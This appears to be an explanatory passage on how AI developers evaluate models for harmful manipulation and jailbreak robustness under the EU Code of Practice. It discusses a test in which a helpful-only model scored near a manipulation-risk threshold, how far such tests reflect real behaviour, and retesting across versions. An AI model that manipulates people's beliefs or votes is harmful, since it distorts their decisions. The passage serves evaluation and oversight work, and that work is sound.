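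In the September 2026 tests, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated, with scores near the ceiling, and because the targets were simulated. Both are real weaknesses, but Anthropic could have identified the second before running the test. If a high score can't change the decision, the evaluator should choose a follow-up test in advance, such as a small study with people and reversible outcomes.

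### What the EU Code asks

The EU Code defines harmful manipulation as a risk from models that influence people. It covers strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists it among four risks that developers under the Code must always assess. The Code covers attacks on the model separately, requiring developers to test their safeguards against jailbreaks and similar pressure.

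According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in ways other than following the Code, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

The Code's appendix on model evaluations neither requires nor forbids harmless targets, and it sets no minimum number of attempts. But developers must ensure their results are a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. They can support this by recording how the test differs from real use and by testing in varied environments. They must also put at least as much effort into bringing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. Where appropriate, test teams should get access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

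A developer that tested only whether a model agrees with false sums would struggle to meet these standards, because it would have to explain why that agreement indicates how the model would influence voters or respond to a jailbreak. Testing a series of increasingly harmful targets, including a restricted set of dangerous ones, would give the developer much better evidence.

### Repeating the test for each new model

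A new model may have different safety training, so the old relationship between harmless and dangerous results may no longer hold. The evaluator should retest the previous model alongside the new one, using the same versions of the attacker and judge. If the previous model's score has changed by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed, and the new model's score isn't comparable with older results. The evaluator should also test both models on the restricted items, including some that nobody has used before.

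Repeating every evaluation is expensive, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lets a developer skip outside evaluation when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. The model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks. It does not qualify if the developer foresees a materially different way for it to cause harm, or knows of any change, including to its safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. A model that does as well as its predecessor on false sums but has new safety training for weapon requests would therefore need further scrutiny before it could qualify.
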